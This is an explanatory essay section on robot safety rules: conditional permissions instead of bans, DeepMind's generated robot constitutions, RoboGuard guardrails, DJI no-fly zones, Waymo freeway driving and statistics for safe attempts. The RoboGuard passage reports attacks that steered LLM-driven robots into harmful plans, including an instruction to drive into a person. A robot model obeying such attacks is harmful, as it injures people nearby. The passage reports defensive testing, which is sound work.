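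*ARC*, the proposal for governing robots at work, sorts tasks by the closest contact each involves with a person. A robot could earn more independence in tasks done near people without touching them. Physically helping someone would always require a live supervisor, and in clinical procedures the robot could only assist authorised healthcare staff. Each permission would cover one robot, one kind of task and one site, and experience in a care home would not count towards permission in a private home.

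In a care home, where staff are present, that is more useful than a complete ban. It does much less for someone who lives alone and needs help dressing early in the morning. *ARC* comes from a small company and proposes thresholds that nobody has validated, so its strict limits on touch are best read as a cautious judgement about current robots.

Conditions can replace a ban on knives too. *Safely and autonomously cutting meat with a collaborative robot arm* describes an arm that cuts meat while a person works beside it. The design limits the speed and torque of the arm's joints, includes an immediate stop, and confines the arm to a region above the cutting board. A household version might let a robot hold a kitchen knife only above the board and only while nobody is within the separation distance. A person would then have to bring the knife to the board, or the developer would need another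 rule for carrying it.

### Rules generated from pictures of hazards

Writing conditions by hand means thinking of the situations in which a rule goes wrong. The Google DeepMind study *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) automated much of this work. A model took ordinary photographs of homes and offices and proposed a dangerous change to each scene, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator drew it. The model then wrote instructions that would be good or bad in that scene, along with rules against following the bad ones. One of the rules was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

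The researchers combined these rules into constitutions, then used a model to revise them. The model repeatedly generated a situation in which a rule gave the wrong result and amended the rule to handle it. For instance, Asimov's first law would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, but an amendment about minimising harm would allow it. A counterexample to "nothing near people" might be a resident who has fallen and needs the robot to bring her a telephone.

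The team measured how often a model's verdicts on instructions agreed with human judgements of whether they were undesirable. It tested each constitution in an ordinary mode and in an adversarial mode, which told the model to swap good and bad but still obey the constitution. The headline figures average the two:

| Constitution | Ordinary | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
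| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same rules after five rounds of revision | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten rounds | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |

The rise from 68.7% to 80.6% is real, but having a constitution helped mostly in the adversarial mode. In the ordinary mode, the unrevised 32 rules agreed with people less often than the model without rules did. Even the constitution with the best average, 84.3%, scored only about four points higher than the model without rules in that mode (87.7% against 83.6%). The comparison is rough because the model without rules was asked a vaguer question. Revision made Asimov's laws worse, so a developer should retest a rule after every amendment.

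The highest-scoring constitution was about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. Few people would check it carefully, even though one of the main advantages of written rules is that they are easy to inspect. The scores come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now long out of date, and they measure agreement about what is undesirable rather than injuries prevented.

The study also shows why one rule won't suit every building. A factory might add a rule that freezes its robots whenever people are around, but a hospital may need robots to work near people. A stopped robot in the factory mainly delays production, while one in the hospital could leave a patient without water or block a corridor during an emergency. If a developer ships both customers the same ban, it will be too weak for the factory or too strict for the hospital.

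### Rules that change with the room

A system can also work out conditions while the robot is running. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, tested on a wheeled robot, starts with three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. It then proceeds in three steps:

1. The robot builds a map that lists the places and objects it has found, including people.
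2. A separate language model, which never receives the user's instructions, applies the general rules to the map and writes specific restrictions in a formal logic.
3. An ordinary program checks the planner's proposed actions against those restrictions. If the plan breaks one, the system replaces it with a plan that complies.

In one test, the user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard added a restriction that stopped it from driving into them. A ban on approaching people would also have prevented the attack, but it would have kept the robot from delivering a parcel to the same person.

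In simulation, the strongest prepared attack got the unprotected robot to carry out harmful plans 92.3% of the time, and RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%. Attackers who could see inside RoboGuard and adapt to it succeeded 5.2% of the time. The robot still completed all ten kinds of safe task, but these only involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, so the test doesn't show how often RoboGuard would block a borderline task such as bringing someone scissors they had asked for.

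The program in step 3 comes with a mathematical proof that the final plan satisfies the restrictions, but the proof doesn't cover whether step 2 wrote the right ones. Most of the remaining failures happened in step 2, for example in cases that required recognising that a hammer can be a weapon. When the model wrote restrictions without reasoning first, the success rate of attacks in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. An inaccurate map can also cause failures, since RoboGuard can't protect someone the robot hasn't noticed.

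Several of the same researchers, with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, have since proposed explicit written rules, safety checks throughout the system, and training data that includes information about safety. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises these proposals. The researchers argue that whether an action is safe depends on context, since pouring hot water is fine if it goes into a mug but not if it goes onto someone's hand. A check on the wording of the request might miss the hand, but a later check that has the camera image could detect it. Such checks add less protection when they rely on the same information, as AutoRT's filter showed.

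### Do conditions fail in more ways?

The main objection to conditions is that they require more judgement than a ban, so they can fail in more ways. A robot obeying a ban on knives only has to recognise a knife, but under the household rule above it also has to judge whether the knife is above the board and whether anyone is near. If it judged each of the three correctly 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only 94% of the time.

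Conditions can also stop holding halfway through a task. If a toddler runs in while a robot is holding a knife, the robot has to decide what to do with it, a problem that a ban on handling knives avoids. *ARC* proposes a fixed sequence for such moments: secure any held object, announce the problem, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait. Developers would have to build and test each step.

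The objection is strongest when a language model has to judge the condition, as in "if the person has agreed" or "if it seems safe", and weaker when a sensor can measure the condition. A laser scanner can enforce a distance without interpreting the task, whereas AutoRT's ban on tasks "involving humans" required a model to interpret the word "involving". Replacing that ban with a distance rule could require less judgement, at least for tasks that don't involve touching a person.

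A developer can reduce the need for judgement further by applying the same condition to everything the robot does. If the robot always slows down near people, whatever it is holding, it will still move slowly when it mistakes a box cutter for a marker pen. A ban on sharp objects would not help in that case, because the robot has not identified the box cutter as sharp.

### DJI's no-fly zones and Waymo's freeways

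Two companies outside household robotics have relaxed bans on operating in certain places, in different ways. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, began building no-fly zones into its products in 2013. The drones would not take off or fly in restricted areas, such as those around major airports, unless the pilot obtained an unlock. In January 2025, DJI replaced the enforced zones in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

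DJI argued that the zones had delayed people who had permission to fly, including public safety agencies. It also noted that US regulators don't require such zones, and that most drones now have to broadcast their identity and location. The company said a similar change in Europe a year earlier had shown no evidence of increased risk. Brendan Schulman, its former head of policy, warned that the effect of the change could be large among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. These pilots are also the most likely to benefit from a ban that works automatically.

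The Federal Aviation Administration recorded 411 reports of drones near airports in the first quarter of 2025, up about 26% from 327 a year earlier. The timing fits Schulman's warning, but the figures can't show that DJI's decision caused the rise. The reports come from pilots, police and the public, and often don't identify the drone's make or confirm that the object was a drone. Publicity about mysterious drones over New Jersey had also just made people more likely to look for them. The reports don't include the number of flights either, so the increase could reflect more flying.

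A single accident is also hard to interpret. Four days before DJI's announcement, a drone damaged a firefighting plane over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. The enforced zones were still in place, and the pilot's lawyers said he had relied on them and they had failed. If the collision had happened a week later, many people would have blamed the switch to warnings.

DJI could get better evidence from its own records by counting how many pilots dismissed a warning and flew on, and how many of them had permission. It could also have removed the zones in some states first and compared those states with the rest. Changing the whole country at once made the effect much harder to measure.

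Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, relaxed its restriction on freeway driving in stages. For years its public service stayed off freeways. In January 2024 it began carrying employees on Phoenix freeways with nobody at the wheel, and it later did the same around San Francisco and Los Angeles. In November 2025 it began offering freeway trips to the public in all three areas, starting with a limited group of riders. Waymo could have stopped at each stage before exposing more people to the risk.

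Before the opening, Waymo had a good safety record on ordinary streets. Through September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and the company calculated that they had about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes on those streets than human drivers would have had. But a car that handles junctions well may still have trouble with debris on a freeway at 65 miles per hour. Waymo acknowledged that dangerous events are rarer on freeways, so its system has fewer chances to learn from them. The company used test tracks and simulation to provide more.

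A trip that moves to the freeway no longer passes through dozens of junctions, so judging the change also requires comparing the harm of the whole trip by each route, not just counting freeway crashes. This is the same net-harm calculation as before, with driving on slower streets as the displaced task.

### How many safe attempts are enough?

Waymo's stages raise the question of how much driving, or how many handovers of a cup, should come before the next one. The 3/n rule used earlier helps to answer this, and it comes from a short calculation. Suppose a robot has a probability p of injuring someone on each attempt. The chance of n attempts in a row without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

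(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

If a robot hands over 10,000 cups without hurting anyone, its injury rate could still be as high as 30 per 100,000. To show that the rate is below the hypothetical fallback harm of 4.2 per 100,000 used earlier, the developer would need about 71,400 handovers without an injury. One robot doing 20 a day would take almost ten years. A fleet of 1,000 would take about four days, but if the robot were dangerous, it could hurt people in many homes at once.

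Requiring zero injuries would also keep out many good robots. A robot with a true injury rate of 2 per 100,000 attempts is twice as safe as this test requires, but it has only a 24% chance of completing 71,400 attempts without an injury. A longer test that allows some injuries is fairer. A test of about 250,000 attempts with no more than five injuries would support the same conclusion at the same confidence, and this robot would pass it about 62% of the time.

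The calculation can be used to check published thresholds. *ARC* would let a robot work with less supervision in a care home after 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one intervention in total. Even if there were none, the true rate could be as high as 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the threshold. Showing that the robot met the threshold would take 1,200 hours without an intervention. Ding and colleagues cut communication with their humanoid 12 times and it stayed upright every time, but it could still fall in up to 22% of cases.

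Deaths are too rare for this method to be practical before release. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. A developer therefore has to combine injury counts with other evidence, such as measured contact forces, staged emergencies and near misses.

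The 3/n rule also assumes that past attempts resemble future ones. Handing ten thousand cups to healthy office workers without an accident is weak evidence that the robot can safely hand one to someone with a tremor. A software update can also change the robot's behaviour, so attempts with an older version should count only if the developer can show that the relevant parts are the same.

### What to require before lifting a ban

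Suppose a care home wants its robot to bring residents water, which "nothing near people" forbids. Before allowing it, whoever is responsible for the rule should ask for the following:

| Requirement | Evidence for the water errand |
|---|---|
| The original reason for the ban no longer applies | The robot's injury rate is below the break-even rate recorded with the ban |
| The machine can check the conditions | A scanner detects residents who are standing, in wheelchairs or on the floor, in poor light and from every side |
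| The robot can end the task safely | In staged interruptions, it puts the cup down and stops without falling or blocking the door |
| The test matches the use | The attempts took place in care homes, with the current software and residents of similar mobility |
| The new rule makes residents better off | Fewer residents go without water or fall while fetching it, and the robot causes few injuries |

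The first permission should be narrower than the evidence seems to allow. The robot might begin by leaving water on a table two metres from the resident while a member of staff watches. It could then work without a watcher, and later bring the cup within the resident's reach. For that last stage, limits on speed and force would have to replace the distance rule, so the developer would need new evidence about contact in addition to the robot's success at the table.

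The developer should decide before the first delivery which events would bring the ban back. In *ARC*, a minor injury or a near miss automatically suspends the permission, while a serious injury, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it. Automatic suspension matters because the staff will depend on the robot by then, and the person deciding whether to switch it off may be the one who would have to carry the water instead.
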